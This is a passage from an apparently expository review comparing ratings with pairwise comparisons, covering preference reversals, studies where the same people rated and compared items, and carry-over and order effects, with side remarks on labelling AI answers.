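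In the matching task, one of the four scores was missing, and people filled in the number that would make the candidates equally attractive. Suppose B's human relations score is missing and someone writes 85. B's real score is 91, higher than this person needed to find the two equally attractive, so the answer implies a preference for B. People's answers typically implied this preference.

Tversky and colleagues explain the difference by the prominence principle, under which the most important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching. Technical knowledge matters most for an engineer, so choosing favors the candidate with more of it. In matching, people have to fill in a number, so they must work out how many points of one score make up for a point of the other. They can choose without working this out, by picking the candidate who is better at the main part of the job.

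This experiment used matching rather than rating, so it can't show how much would change if comparisons replaced ratings. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (Fischer and Hawkins, 1993) included rating scales. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they made choices or judged how strongly they preferred one option than when they did matching or gave monetary values. Ratings fell in between. The principle therefore predicts that an item gains from comparison if it is better on the most important attribute, but the gain over ratings should be smaller than the gain over matching.

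Nowlis and Simonson (1997), in *Attribute-task compatibility as a determinant of consumer preference reversals*, compared ratings with choices directly. They distinguished attributes that are easy to compare precisely, such as price, from attributes such as brand name, which are harder to compare but mean more when people consider a product by itself. They proposed that price matters more when people compare products and brand matters more when people rate them. A cheap product from a weaker brand should therefore do better in comparisons than in ratings.

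In one of their experiments, people saw several products together, and some chose one while others rated how likely they were to buy each. Those who chose tended to prefer cheaper products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while those who rated favoured more expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic. Everyone saw the same set, so separate evaluation can't be the cause. Telling people that microwave prices ranged from $99 to $299 did not reduce the reversal. Hsee and colleagues think this is consistent with their account, because most people already know roughly what a microwave costs. They conclude that changing the question can by itself reverse preferences, for reasons that evaluability does not explain.

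These explanations often make the same prediction. All three would predict that the dictionary with more entries gains from a comparison, because the number of entries is hard to judge alone, is easy to compare precisely, and may be what matters most to a music student. To separate evaluability from importance, Hsee had to change what people knew about an attribute without changing its importance, as he did with distortion.

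### Gambles and the way people form an answer

Much of the early work on preference reversals used pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. People often choose the safer gamble but ask for a higher price to sell the riskier one. The usual explanation is that an attribute counts for more when it resembles the answer. Selling prices and prizes are both in dollars, so a large prize raises the price people ask. People should therefore favor the safer gamble more when they choose than when they set prices. Ratings aren't in dollars, so this principle predicts no such shift between ratings and choices unless the rating scale resembles the prize in some other way.

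Schkade and Johnson (1989), cited by Hsee and colleagues, used a computer to trace how people looked up information about gambles. One experiment compared pricing with choice, and another compared pricing with rating. People took much less time to choose than to judge, and when choosing they often compared the gambles directly instead of considering each in turn. When they priced or rated a gamble, they frequently started at one point on the scale and adjusted from there. That starting point depended heavily on whichever part of the gamble best matched the scale. In a third experiment, changing the starting point significantly reduced reversals between prices and ratings. If starting points also distort ratings relative to choices, the gamble with the less favourable starting point should do better in a comparison than in ratings.

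Goldstein and Einhorn proposed expression theory, in which a preference can stay the same while people express it differently. The theory is close to the measurement models that assume a latent quality. *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values* develops it into a model in which someone with consistent preferences can choose gamble A over gamble B and still rate B as more attractive.

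This can happen only if the rule people use to rate gambles varies with the gamble, for example if they spread gambles with large prizes over a wider part of the scale. If a higher underlying value always led to a higher rating, the ratings would keep the original order, however unevenly a person used the scale. Whichever gamble the varying rule had pushed down would do better in a comparison. To predict which gamble that is, a researcher must first specify the rule, since otherwise the idea could fit a reversal in either direction.

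Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) compared this theory with an alternative in which people keep the same values for prizes and probabilities but combine them differently in different tasks. In their account, people add the two values when they rate a gamble and multiply them when they price it. Suppose one gamble offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 30% chance of $35. If a person values $50 at 1 and smaller prizes in proportion, adding gives 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 for the first gamble and 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 for the second, so the first gets the higher rating. Multiplying gives 0.18 and 0.21, so the second gets the higher price. If people also multiply when they choose, comparisons would favor gambles with neither a very low probability nor a very small prize, but the difference between ratings and prices doesn't establish that people multiply when choosing.

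*How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* (2004) suggests that some of the reversals between choosing and pricing came from how the gambles were presented. Its experiments varied whether people evaluated gambles jointly or separately, and whether they chose or set prices. In both tasks, people preferred the riskier gambles when evaluating them separately and the safer gambles when evaluating them jointly. This fits poorly with the idea that answering in dollars causes the reversal. It doesn't rule out that the type of question matters in other settings, since Nowlis and Simonson found such an effect with all the products in view.

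### How far the results carry over

These experiments show that reversals can occur, but not how often they occur between ordinary items. Hsee's pairs set a large advantage on one attribute against a disadvantage on another. Many ordinary pairs have no such conflict, because one item is better in most ways or the two are nearly alike. Hsee also points out that a reversal can happen only if the item that is better on the hard-to-judge attribute wins the joint evaluation, and he assumes that it does in most of his discussion. If 5% of pairs had a suitable conflict and half the judges reversed on those pairs, strict reversals would occur in only 2.5% of all judgments.

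Most of Hsee's separate evaluations also differ from ordinary rating because each participant saw only one item and had nothing to compare it with. Someone who rates 50 essays in a row can remember the earlier ones and soon learns what a typical essay looks like. Hsee and colleagues acknowledge this difference and describe joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a continuum.

When different groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from oil ponds, their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Frederick and Fischhoff (1998) found that people were much more sensitive to scale when the same person evaluated several goods of different sizes. We should therefore expect smaller reversals in a long rating task, where each rater sees many items, than in an experiment where each person sees only one, especially if the raters see examples of good and bad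 items first.

Another limit is that the experiments describe items simply. They described a CD changer with little more than two numbers and a brand, which makes it easy to notice that one number is larger. People who judge a painting or an essay have to find the differences themselves. *The Limits of Attraction* (2016) examines a related effect, in which adding a third, inferior option makes one of the original two more popular. Its researchers knew of only five studies that had found this effect with less artificial items, and they could not replicate any of them. These failed replications are not direct evidence against reversals between separate and joint evaluation, but they are a reason for caution because both lines of research use many of the same kinds of items.

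*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) found that adding a third option changed the reversals. A result from a pair shown alone may therefore not hold when people see that pair with other options.

The experiments are more useful for predicting where reversals will occur than for estimating how many there will be. Reversals are most likely when one item has an obvious flaw and the other has a shortcoming that few people would notice without a comparison. Studies of people who judge AI outputs would be needed to show whether they also attend to different qualities when rating one item and when choosing between two.

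### Which order is the better guide

When the two methods give opposite orders, Hsee and colleagues think that joint evaluation is usually better because it makes people see what they would give up. The dinnerware experiment is the clearest case, because nobody who wants intact plates and cups should pay more for 24 than for the same 24 plus another 7. People did so only when they judged each set alone.

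They also cite Frisch and Jones (1993), who asked people to recall a decision that had turned out either very well or very badly. The two kinds of decision differed most in whether people had considered alternatives. This gives general support for comparing options, but people who know that a decision went badly may remember it as less careful than it was.

One argument for separate evaluation is that people live with what they choose without the alternative beside it. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two loudspeakers at the same price, one of which sounds slightly better but looks ugly. A buyer who hears both in the shop may choose the ugly one, but at home has nothing to compare the sound with and sees the ugly speaker every day. Judging each speaker alone might have predicted the buyer's satisfaction better.

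Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, generalized this to claim that people who compare options overestimate how much the differences will affect them. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the experiments in 2021. In the first, people who saw several scenarios together predicted a larger difference in happiness between selling 80 and 160 copies of a book than people who saw one scenario each. As Hsee and Zhang had found, they did not overpredict the difference between scenarios that differed in kind instead of amount. The experiment compared their predictions with how other people imagined they would feel, not with how anyone felt after selling books. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a catalogue of repeated studies, records the overall outcome as mixed.

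The loudspeaker argument works only when a difference that is hard to judge alone also matters little in use. That may be true of a slight improvement in sound, but it is much less likely to be true of the dictionaries, because a student who owns the smaller one will look up words that aren't in it, even if they never see the larger one. Hsee and colleagues conclude that the choice of method should depend on the goal. Joint evaluation is probably better for finding the most valuable option, and separate evaluation may be better for predicting how much someone will enjoy an option that they will experience without the alternatives present.

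Expression theory treats both orders as reports of one preference, so the task would be to correct for how people use each kind of answer rather than to decide which kind to believe. Some psychologists doubt that there is always a single preference to recover, and think that people partly form their preferences while answering. The reversals alone can't settle this disagreement, because they can arise either from stable preferences that people express differently or from preferences that people form while answering.

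## Studies in which the same people rated items and also compared them

Most of the laboratory reversals come from studies in which one group judged each item on its own and another group compared the items. These studies show that the majority preference differed between the groups, but measuring how often people's choices contradict their own ratings requires the same people to do both tasks.

In *Rating vs. Preference* (2011), Yannakakis and Hallam had people play games in pairs. Players rated each game as soon as they had finished it and compared the two after the second. The ratings therefore always came first, and players answered twice as many rating questions as comparison questions.

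In one of the two studies, 76 children aged 8 to 10 played 90-second versions of Bug-Smasher, a physical game on interactive tiles. The versions differed in speed and in the spacing of the opponents. The children rated how much fun each version was on a thermometer-shaped scale from 0 to 10, in half-point steps. They then chose the more enjoyable of the two versions and could not call it a tie.

Of the 105 usable pairs, 35 had equal ratings. Yannakakis and Hallam scored each of the other 70 as +1 if the ratings and the choice favoured the same version and −1 if they didn't. The average score was 0.857, which means that the choice contradicted the ratings in (1 − 0.857)/2, or 7%, of these pairs (5 of 70). The paper's text gives a mismatch of 16.6%, but this doesn't follow from the average under any of the three rules for counting ties.

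The ratings and comparisons agree for 93% of pairs if we drop pairs with equal ratings, 79% if we count those pairs as half agreement, and 62% if we count them as disagreement. A third of the pairs had equal ratings even though the scale had about 20 steps, so a finer scale does not always get rid of ties. Some children may have given high marks to everything, or found two versions equally fun and then picked one because they had to.

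The other study used Maze-Ball, a computer game in which the player steers a ball through a maze, collecting tokens and avoiding opponents. Thirty-six adults played eight versions with different camera behaviour. They rated seven feelings from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), and in the comparisons they could also answer that both games had produced the feeling equally or that neither had. The match score averaged 0.744 across the seven feelings, ranging from 0.619 for anxiety to 0.925 for fun. Among pairs with a clear winner in both tasks, strict reversals occurred on 13% on average, 19% for anxiety and 4% for fun. The paper doesn't report the number of ties, so we can only apply the rule that drops them.

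Yannakakis and Hallam suggest that the order of the questions may explain why ratings and comparisons agreed better for some feelings than for others. Fun came first in both questionnaires, while excitement and relaxation, for which agreement was weaker, came last. Another possible explanation is that changing the camera made little difference to how anxious people felt.

### Closer agreement than the replays predict

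Yannakakis and Hallam also report effects of the order in which people played the games, not the order in which they answered the questionnaires. Each person played a pair of versions in both orders, such as fast then slow and later slow then fast, so a player who favoured the later game both times favoured a different version each time. The children's ratings leaned significantly towards the later game (p = 0.0097). Their comparisons leaned the same way, but not significantly (p = 0.224). In Maze-Ball, Yannakakis and Hallam report significant effects of playing order on the ratings of fun, challenge, boredom and relaxation, but none on the comparisons.

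In these replays, the children's retest agreement was 52% for ratings, hardly better than chance, and 66% for comparisons. If the errors in the two tasks were independent, the retest benchmark would predict that ratings and comparisons match on only 56% of pairs, but they matched on 93%.

The table gives the same calculation for every feeling, using the statistics in the paper and leaving out ties.

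| Game and feeling | Ratings, same order on replay | Comparisons, same choice on replay | Expected match between tasks | Observed match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-Smasher, fun | 52% | 66% | 56% | 93% |
| Maze-Ball, fun | 63% | 55% | 58% | 96% |
| Maze-Ball, frustration | 75% | 81% | 78% | 94% |
| Maze-Ball, challenge | 50% | 56% | 50% | 87% |
| Maze-Ball, boredom | 67% | 89% | 75% | 83% |
| Maze-Ball, relaxation | 75% | 63% | 68% | 83% |
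| Maze-Ball, excitement | 80% | 69% | 74% | 82% |
| Maze-Ball, anxiety | 80% | 56% | 63% | 81% |
| Maze-Ball, all seven | 69% | 65% | 67% | 87% |

The Maze-Ball figures for single feelings come from at most 56 pairs each, so any one of them could be quite inaccurate. But the observed match is higher than the expected match in every row, so whatever led a player to rate one version higher on a given occasion must usually have influenced the comparison in the same direction.

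One possible reason is that both answers were about the same two sessions. A child who kept missing the bugs in the slow version may really have had less fun with it that time, and more fun on the replay. A tendency to favour the later game would also shift both answers the same way. Or the players may have remembered their ratings and chosen the game with the higher one, which would be carry-over. All three would produce the pattern in the table, and the data can't separate them because the ratings always came first.

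*Ratings are Overrated!* argues against ratings partly because of order effects and inconsistency. The children's results support that argument, since their comparisons were more repeatable than their ratings, but the adults' results don't, since their ratings and comparisons were about equally repeatable.

### Orders averaged over many people

In *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* (Kattner and Gast, 2022), 145 people rated 20 abstract paintings from −10 to 10, chose the one they liked better in each of the 190 possible pairs, and then rated all the paintings again. The task took about 12 minutes, or roughly three seconds per answer, so people had little time to forget their first ratings.

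The Bradley–Terry model fitted the choices well. It estimated the best-liked painting's strength at 16.6 times that of the least-liked one, so the best-liked painting should be chosen in 94% of comparisons between the two. It was chosen by 137 of 144 people (95%).

The average ratings rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of a painting's strength, which is its latent quality in the Bradley–Terry model. This relationship accounted for 89% of the variation in the first set of average ratings and 97% in the second. When one painting had twice the strength of another, and so won two times out of three, its average first rating was about 1.6 points higher. Kattner and Gast stress that the ratings shouldn't be read as ratios, so a painting rated 4 isn't necessarily liked twice as much as one rated 2. This doesn't affect using the ratings to rank paintings.

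These are averages over 144 people, so they hide both individual error and differences in taste. The average ratings of the best-liked and least-liked paintings were only 6.5 points apart, while individual ratings of each had a standard deviation of more than 4 points, so many people's order of preference must have been quite different from the average one.

The comparisons set a minimum for how often a person's choices conflict with their ratings, because no set of ratings can fit a circle of preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A). An average person produced 39 circles among the 1,140 possible triples of paintings. Each pair belongs to 18 triples, so at least 3 of that person's 190 choices must conflict with any order the ratings could give. The real number is probably much higher, since many conflicts don't create a circle.

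The second set of ratings may have matched the comparisons better because the comparisons influenced it. After seeing each painting 19 times, people may have remembered which ones they usually picked. Another possible reason is that they knew the whole set by then, whereas they had rated the first painting before seeing the other 19. The paintings' average rating also rose, from −0.32 to 0.56, and it rose more for some artists than for others, so the order of the averages could have changed slightly.

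In a second experiment, 197 people judged 20 photographs of young adults' faces. Everyone compared all the pairs and rated the faces afterwards, but only about half had also rated them beforehand. The straight-line relationship accounted for 93% of the variation in the ratings given before the comparisons and 98% in those from people who rated only afterwards. Average orders can therefore match closely even when the ratings come from people who had not rated the faces before comparing them. However, those people might have based their ratings on their earlier choices, and the comparison scores came from everyone, including those who had rated first.

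The Bradley–Terry model did not fit the choices between faces when Kattner and Gast pooled all participants, but it did fit when they analysed men and women separately. The two groups put the faces in slightly different orders. The pooled model probably failed partly because the participants had different tastes, although a misfit is also harder to detect in a smaller group.

In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021) asked 100 people to judge how human-like an animated speaker's movements were. Machine-learning models had generated the speaker's gestures. Each person saw ten pairs of videos, and within each pair the speaker said the same sentence with different gestures. Participants compared the two videos, with "equal" as an option, and also rated each one from 1 to 5. About half did the ratings first and the rest did the comparisons first.

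Wolfert and colleagues calculated each video's average rating and average comparison score, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. Kendall's tau between the two sets of averages was 0.46, or 0.44 without the ties. This is close to the highest value possible given how much people disagreed with one another. For averages of 12 people, reliability was 0.62 for the ratings and 0.77 for the comparisons, where 1 means that averages from different raters would agree perfectly. Two averages with these reliabilities and independent errors can have a correlation of at most √(0.62 × 0.77), or 0.69, which is equivalent to a tau of about 0.49 if the scores follow a bell curve.

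The comparison scores also measured something slightly different from the ratings. Suppose two very good videos were paired with each other, and a mediocre video was paired with a poor one. The very good videos would both get high ratings but might split the votes, while the mediocre one would win nearly every vote. Even perfectly consistent people would then give the mediocre video a higher comparison score but a lower rating than the very good ones. But people had to play and rate both videos in a pair before moving on, so they were not really rating each video in isolation, and this probably made the two tasks more similar.

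### Image quality and recommender systems

In *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons*, a study of video quality by Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues, the choice of pairs also affected how closely the ratings and comparisons matched. They found a strong linear relationship between the mean opinion score (MOS), which is the average rating an image or video receives, and the score they calculated from comparisons, but the line differed depending on the content.

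Suppose people compare versions of a football clip with each other and versions of an interview with each other, but never football with the interview. Their comparisons rank the versions of each clip but can't show whether the best football version looks better than the best interview version. Ratings can show this, at least roughly. When Zerman and colleagues added comparisons between different content, the comparison scores became more precise and more closely related to the ratings. Some of the earlier mismatch therefore came from missing comparisons rather than from people valuing different things in the two tasks.

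Ratings can also hide small differences that people notice when they have to choose. Gur, Rubin and colleagues (1997), in *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality*, had three radiologists judge 140 pairs of chest X-rays twice, once by choosing the better image and once with a five-category scale. When choosing, they picked the uncompressed image over the compressed one 66.8% of the time. The five-category scale was significantly worse at detecting small differences. The radiologists seem to have viewed the images side by side for both tasks, so the scale itself probably hid the differences. That also makes the scale closer to a comparison with five possible answers than to a rating of one image.

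Two papers from 2011 are about recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on what people like. In *An Exploratory Work in Using Comparisons Instead of Ratings*, Jones, Brun and colleagues conclude from two user studies that ratings are coherent with comparisons and "to some extent equivalent" to them. In *Comparisons Instead of Ratings*, Jones, Brun and Boyer report that comparisons were almost 20% more stable over time than ratings. This difference may not be general, though, as the adults who played Maze-Ball were slightly more consistent in their ratings than in their comparisons.

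### When ratings decide which pairs people compare

*Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* appears to show very close agreement. Ten people rated 15 ultrasound sensations on the forearm from −3 to 3, then compared the ones with similar ratings. Each person's scores from before and after the comparisons had a correlation above 0.8.

But the researchers calculated the later scores with the Bradley–Terry model instead of having people rate the sensations again. They used people's actual choices where a pair had been compared, and assumed that the sensation with the higher rating would have won each skipped pair. People skipped an average of 64 of the 105 pairs, so the earlier ratings supplied more than half of the results that went into the later scores.

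If a participant had decided every comparison by coin toss, the combined results would still have matched the ratings on about 81% of pairs, counting equal ratings as half a match. A high correlation is therefore partly a product of the method. The individual results are more useful because they include some reversals. For example, two sensations that differed only in speed swapped order in one participant's scores after the comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that some of the skipped pairs might also have reversed if people had compared them.

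In *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (Dery, 2022), students in a university course graded one another's presentations from 1 to 5, and a program had them compare two presentations only when they had given both the same grade. The comparisons were useful because students graded generously. In one session, 27 students graded 10 projects, and every project had a median grade of either "Outstanding" or "Very Good".

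The students could say which of two equally graded projects they preferred, but Dery's program did not offer a tie, so a student with no preference also had to pick one. The method also can't show how often comparisons contradict ratings, because a student who gave one project a 5 and another a 4 never had to compare them.

### Which order people recognise as their own

When a person's ratings and comparisons rank items differently, researchers can ask the person which ranking is right. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, 600 crowd workers judged ten well-known paintings by rating them from one to five stars, by assigning each painting any positive whole number, and by comparing all 45 pairs. They then saw the three resulting rankings, without knowing which method had produced each one, and judged how well each reflected their preferences.

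The ranking from comparisons got an average score of 4.30 out of 5, against 3.89 for stars and 3.74 for free numbers. Of the 448 workers who had a single favourite, 243 (54%) picked the ranking from comparisons, 107 picked stars and 98 picked free numbers.

This result supports using comparisons to get an order that people accept, but it doesn't show that one comparison is more accurate than one rating. Each painting appeared in nine comparisons but received only one star rating, so errors in the comparisons had more chance to cancel out. Rating ten paintings on five star levels also forces ties. Even a worker who used each level twice would leave five pairs tied. But ratings also did worse than comparisons when people could choose any number, so ties probably don't fully explain the difference.

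The experiment used all six possible orders of the methods, with 100 workers in each. Workers were more likely to favour the ranking from the method they had used last, which the researchers call a memory bias. Workers may have recognised their most recent answers, but they also knew the paintings better by then, so those answers may have been more accurate. The ranking from comparisons was still the most favoured in all six groups.

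Wolfert and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked people which method they preferred. People who rated the gesture videos before comparing them reliably preferred comparing, while those who compared first had no reliable preference.

Another way to examine the influence of one task on the other is to collect some ratings away from any choice. In *Looking Time Predicts Choice but Not Aesthetic Value*, people rated objects in two kinds of trial. In some trials, they saw two different objects, chose one and then rated them. In baseline trials, they saw two identical objects, so they gave a rating without making a choice. For each person, the researchers then fitted a curve for the chance of choosing the left object:

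P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^−*A*(*x* − *B*))

Here *x* is the left object's rating minus the right object's rating. *A* measures how strongly choices follow ratings, and *B* corrects for a tendency to favour one side. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in ratings in place of the difference in latent quality. The researchers fitted it once with the ratings that followed a choice and once with the baseline ratings. If *A* is much larger in the first fit, people may have adjusted their ratings to match what they had just chosen.

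This approach can show whether choices affect later ratings, but not whether ratings affect later choices. Everyone rated first in the game studies, the touch study, Kattner and Gast's experiment with paintings, and the study of experts on Chinese paintings. People in these studies mostly ordered the items similarly in both tasks, but this may be partly because they had already rated them.

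## Whether an earlier rating changes a later comparison

Carry-over from ratings could also matter outside research, because some interfaces for labelling AI answers have people rate the answers before comparing them. Companies that test food and other consumer products face the same problem. The standards organisation ASTM lists question order among three of the biggest challenges in measuring what people like and choose.

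Carry-over fits into Thurstone's model as one extra term:

P(A beats B) = Φ((*a* − *b* + *w*(*x* − *y*)) / *σ*)

As before, *a* and *b* are the latent qualities. The ratings this person gave A and B are *x* and *y*, and *σ*, which replaces *c*√2, is the standard deviation of the error in the whole comparison. The weight *w* measures carry-over. It is 0 if the earlier ratings don't affect the choice, and 0.5 if a one-point gap between them affects it as much as a half-point difference in latent quality.

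Suppose A and B are equally good, but Ana happens to rate A one point higher. Without carry-over, she would pick A 50% of the time, but if *w* is 0.5 and *σ* is 1, she would pick A with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%.

Carry-over also matters when one item really is better. In the earlier example, A was better by 0.5 points, the rating error was 1 point per item, and the comparison error was about 1 point in total. The table adds carry-over to that example, using unrounded ratings.

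| | No carry-over | *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison favours the better item | 69% | 73% |
| Comparison matches the ratings | 55% | 72% |

Agreement rises by 17 points but accuracy by only 4, so a study that measured only agreement would overstate the reliability of both methods. Accuracy rises slightly because the rating came from a separate look at the items, and combining two impressions averages out some of the error. But in this example, once the rating error exceeds about 1.6 points per item, rating first makes comparisons less accurate.

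### How a rating could influence a choice

The simplest explanation is that people remember their scores and choose the item with the higher one, either to avoid contradicting themselves or to save effort. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, many workers found it hard to rate paintings with any number they liked because they had to remember the numbers they had already given. This suggests that people sometimes keep earlier scores in mind when choosing new ones, but it doesn't show that they use those scores to choose between paintings.

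Rating an item might also make an opinion of it come to mind more easily. Fazio, Powell and Williams (1989) timed how quickly people said whether they liked various products, and later let them choose some of the products to keep. The faster people had answered, the better their choices matched their stated attitudes. Stating an opinion tends to make it quicker to state again, so rating an item could make later choices more consistent. However, the experiment measured speed but did not manipulate it, so fast answers may have come from people with stronger preferences.

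Unlike remembering a score, having an opinion that comes to mind easily should reduce the comparison error, *σ*, without pulling the choice towards a mistaken rating. If the error in the example fell by half, people would pick the better item 84% of the time instead of 69%. But if Ana liked two items equally, she would still pick each half the time, even if she happened to rate one higher. Pairs of items that people like about equally are therefore useful for distinguishing the two explanations.

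Rating can also change what people think the comparison is about. If Ana has just rated three answers for accuracy, she may take "the better answer" to mean the more accurate one. Someone who has not rated them might choose the one that is easier to read. In the model, using a different criterion changes *a* and *b* themselves, and this could happen even if Ana has forgotten the scores she gave.

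The question may instead change what people want to do. Someone who has just described themselves as generous may feel that they should give more to charity. Psychologists have studied this kind of effect mostly with questions about people's own habits and intentions. It is less clear why rating a painting would create a similar sense of obligation.

### Experiments that vary the order of ratings and comparisons

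At least three experiments have varied whether people rated or compared the same items first. None reports, for each order, how often people's choices matched their own ratings, which would best show whether the first task affected the second.

The most direct test is Wolfert and colleagues' study of animated speakers' gestures, which randomly assigned people to rate first or compare first. Each pair showed one video from a complete gesture model and one from a version of the model that lacked either the speech audio or the transcript. Task order had no significant effect on how often people chose the complete model (p = 0.750) or on how much their choices depended on which reduced version they saw (p = 0.094). It had no significant effect on the ratings either.

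These averages are a weak test of carry-over. Carry-over would make each person favour whichever video they happened to rate higher. If some people overrate the complete model by chance and others overrate the reduced one, these effects mostly cancel out in the averages. In the worked example, carry-over strong enough to raise agreement from 55% to 72% raises the better item's share of choices only from 69% to 73%. Wolfert and colleagues had about 500 comparisons in each order, enough to measure the difference between the two shares to within about 6 points at best, so they could easily have missed a 4-point shift.

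They also found that a page of comparisons took about 25 seconds and a page of ratings about 31. This difference did not depend significantly on which task came first (p = 0.600), so the times give no evidence that people who had already rated the videos answered the comparisons from memory. But people probably spent much of that time watching the videos, so a small time saving would be hard to detect.

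Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017), in *Subliminal influence on preferences?*, varied the order of rating and choosing in a study designed to test whether hearing a pleasant or unpleasant sound with a picture changes how much people like the picture. In their first experiment, people saw drawings of eight cars, each paired with either pleasant or unpleasant sounds. They rated each car from −100 to 100 and chose four times which of two cars they would want to buy, always between one paired with pleasant sounds and one paired with unpleasant sounds. About half of the 111 people in the analysis rated first.

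People chose the cars with pleasant sounds more often, and task order made no detectable difference (p = 0.979). The data were 4.3 times as likely if order had no effect on choices as if it did, which Heycke and colleagues describe as weak evidence for no effect. The result is somewhat more informative than the one for gestures, because people who rated first clearly gave higher ratings to the cars with pleasant sounds, and carry-over should have pushed their choices toward those cars. Still, with only four choices per person, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

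The ratings may have been more sensitive to order. People who chose before rating did not rate the cars with pleasant sounds significantly higher. But the test for a difference between the two groups was inconclusive (p = 0.080), and the data were almost as likely with a difference as without one.

In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, 200 workers compared the paintings before scoring them, while the other 400 first rated them with stars, numbers of their own choosing, or both. The researchers did not report whether the order of the tasks affected how closely star ratings and comparisons agreed, but they published all 39,000 answers, so someone could calculate this.

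That calculation would need care, because carry-over can work in both directions. Workers who compared first may have adjusted their star ratings to fit their earlier choices. If agreement were 80% in both orders, there could be no carry-over, or it could be equally strong in both directions.

The published answers also allow a test that does not depend on the star ratings, which is to count circles of preferences, where a worker prefers painting A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ratings cannot form circles, so workers who follow their earlier ratings when they compare should produce fewer of them than workers who compare first. Workers who had already rated the paintings also knew them better, which could itself reduce circles, so a small difference would not prove that the scores themselves mattered.

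### Self-reports before choices about money

Larger experiments show that answering on a rating scale can affect later choices, although participants rated themselves instead of a set of items. In *Order Effects in Eliciting Preferences*, Kopsacheilis and Goerg (2023) ran three studies with 1,000 people each. Participants rated their willingness to take risks, wait for a benefit and share with charity, each from 0 to 10. They also made decisions about money that measured the same three things.

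To measure risk-taking, the researchers asked people to choose 31 times between a lottery and a guaranteed amount. To measure patience, they asked people to choose 25 times between 100 units of money now and an equal or larger amount in a year. To measure generosity, they asked people to divide a sum between themselves and a charity. For each of the three preferences, the researchers randomly assigned each person to do either the self-ratings or the money task first.

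In the second study, one participant in twenty received real money based on one of their answers. People who first answered a single question rating their generosity allocated an average of £3.93 out of £10 to charity, 24% more than the £3.18 allocated by those who decided about the money first. Kopsacheilis and Goerg suggest that people want to live up to the image they have just given of themselves. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Capraro and colleagues in which asking people what was morally right increased later donations by about 44%.

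The effect was less consistent for the other preferences. With imaginary money, people who rated their patience first made more patient choices. In the second study, which used real money, the difference was small and not significant (p = 0.274). Rating their willingness to take risks first had no significant effect on people's risk choices in any of the studies. An earlier rating can therefore change a later choice, depending on which preference is rated and whether the money is real.

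If people made their choices in the money task match their earlier self-ratings, and those choices had no effect on later self-ratings, the two measures should correlate more strongly when the self-ratings came first. Each cell of the table gives the correlation for people who did the money task first, followed by the correlation for people who rated themselves first.

| Study | Risk | Patience | Generosity |
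|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary money, general self-rating questions | 0.27 / 0.17 | 0.49 / 0.27 | 0.28 / 0.34 |
| Real money, general self-rating questions | 0.28 / 0.14 | 0.49 / 0.28 | 0.41 / 0.37 |
| Imaginary money, self-rating questions about finance | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.41 / 0.38 | 0.31 / 0.26 |

When the self-rating question about patience was general, people's ratings matched their choices about money much better if they made the choices first. Kopsacheilis and Goerg think people interpreted the general question in different ways. Someone who rates their willingness to "give up something today" might think about dieting, then make choices about money. Someone who has just made 25 choices about money will probably think about money when rating their patience. Specifying finance in the question gave everyone the same context, and the order of the tasks then made almost no difference.

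This supports the idea that one task can change what people think the next one is about. It also shows why agreement alone is a poor measure of carry-over from ratings to choices. Generosity had the clearest effect on later decisions but no significant difference in correlation, and an effect that pushes everyone towards giving more can leave the correlation unchanged.

The researchers put each self-rating directly before or after the matching money task, so they regard their estimates as an upper limit on the effects when the tasks are further apart. The effects might also be weaker when people rate items instead of themselves. Rating a painting 6 out of 7 reveals little about the rater's character, so people may feel less need to act consistently with that rating.

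### Mistakes that a rating could pass on

If rating items affects later comparisons of them, systematic errors in the ratings would affect the comparisons too. Hitczenko (2017), in *Battery Order Effects on Relative Ratings in Likert Scales*, found that the order of the items affected their ratings in three years of a US survey with between 1,805 and 3,170 respondents a year. Respondents rated eight ways of paying, such as cash and credit cards, for cost, security and four other characteristics, and each saw the items in one of six randomly assigned orders.

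The further apart two items were in the list, the more likely the later one was to get the lower rating. Chance cannot easily explain this, because each order tended to shift the ratings in the same way every year, even though mostly different people saw it each time. If Ana rates answer A at the top of a page and answer C at the bottom, C may get a lower score partly because of its position. If her ratings carry over into a later comparison, she would then be less likely to pick C, even if the comparison presented the two answers fairly.

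The previous item can also affect a rating. In an experiment in *Sequential effects in preference decision*, 16 people rated faces one after another and gave neutral faces higher ratings after a face they liked than after one they liked less (p = 0.005). An average item that follows a very good one could therefore be rated too highly and later win a comparison because of that rating.

How much thought people give to a rating may also affect how far apart the scores are. *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people who rated a service before writing a review with people who wrote the review first. Rating first led to higher scores for good service and lower scores for bad service. The researchers attribute this to quick emotional reactions, which writing a review gives people time to reconsider. If they are right, quick ratings would widen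 the gaps between items' scores, and wider gaps would affect later comparisons more at the same value of *w*.

Wang and colleagues also analysed about 7.7 million reviews and found more extreme ratings on Yelp, where people rate first, than on the film site Letterboxd, where they write first. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the sites have different users who review different things.

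### When the choice comes first

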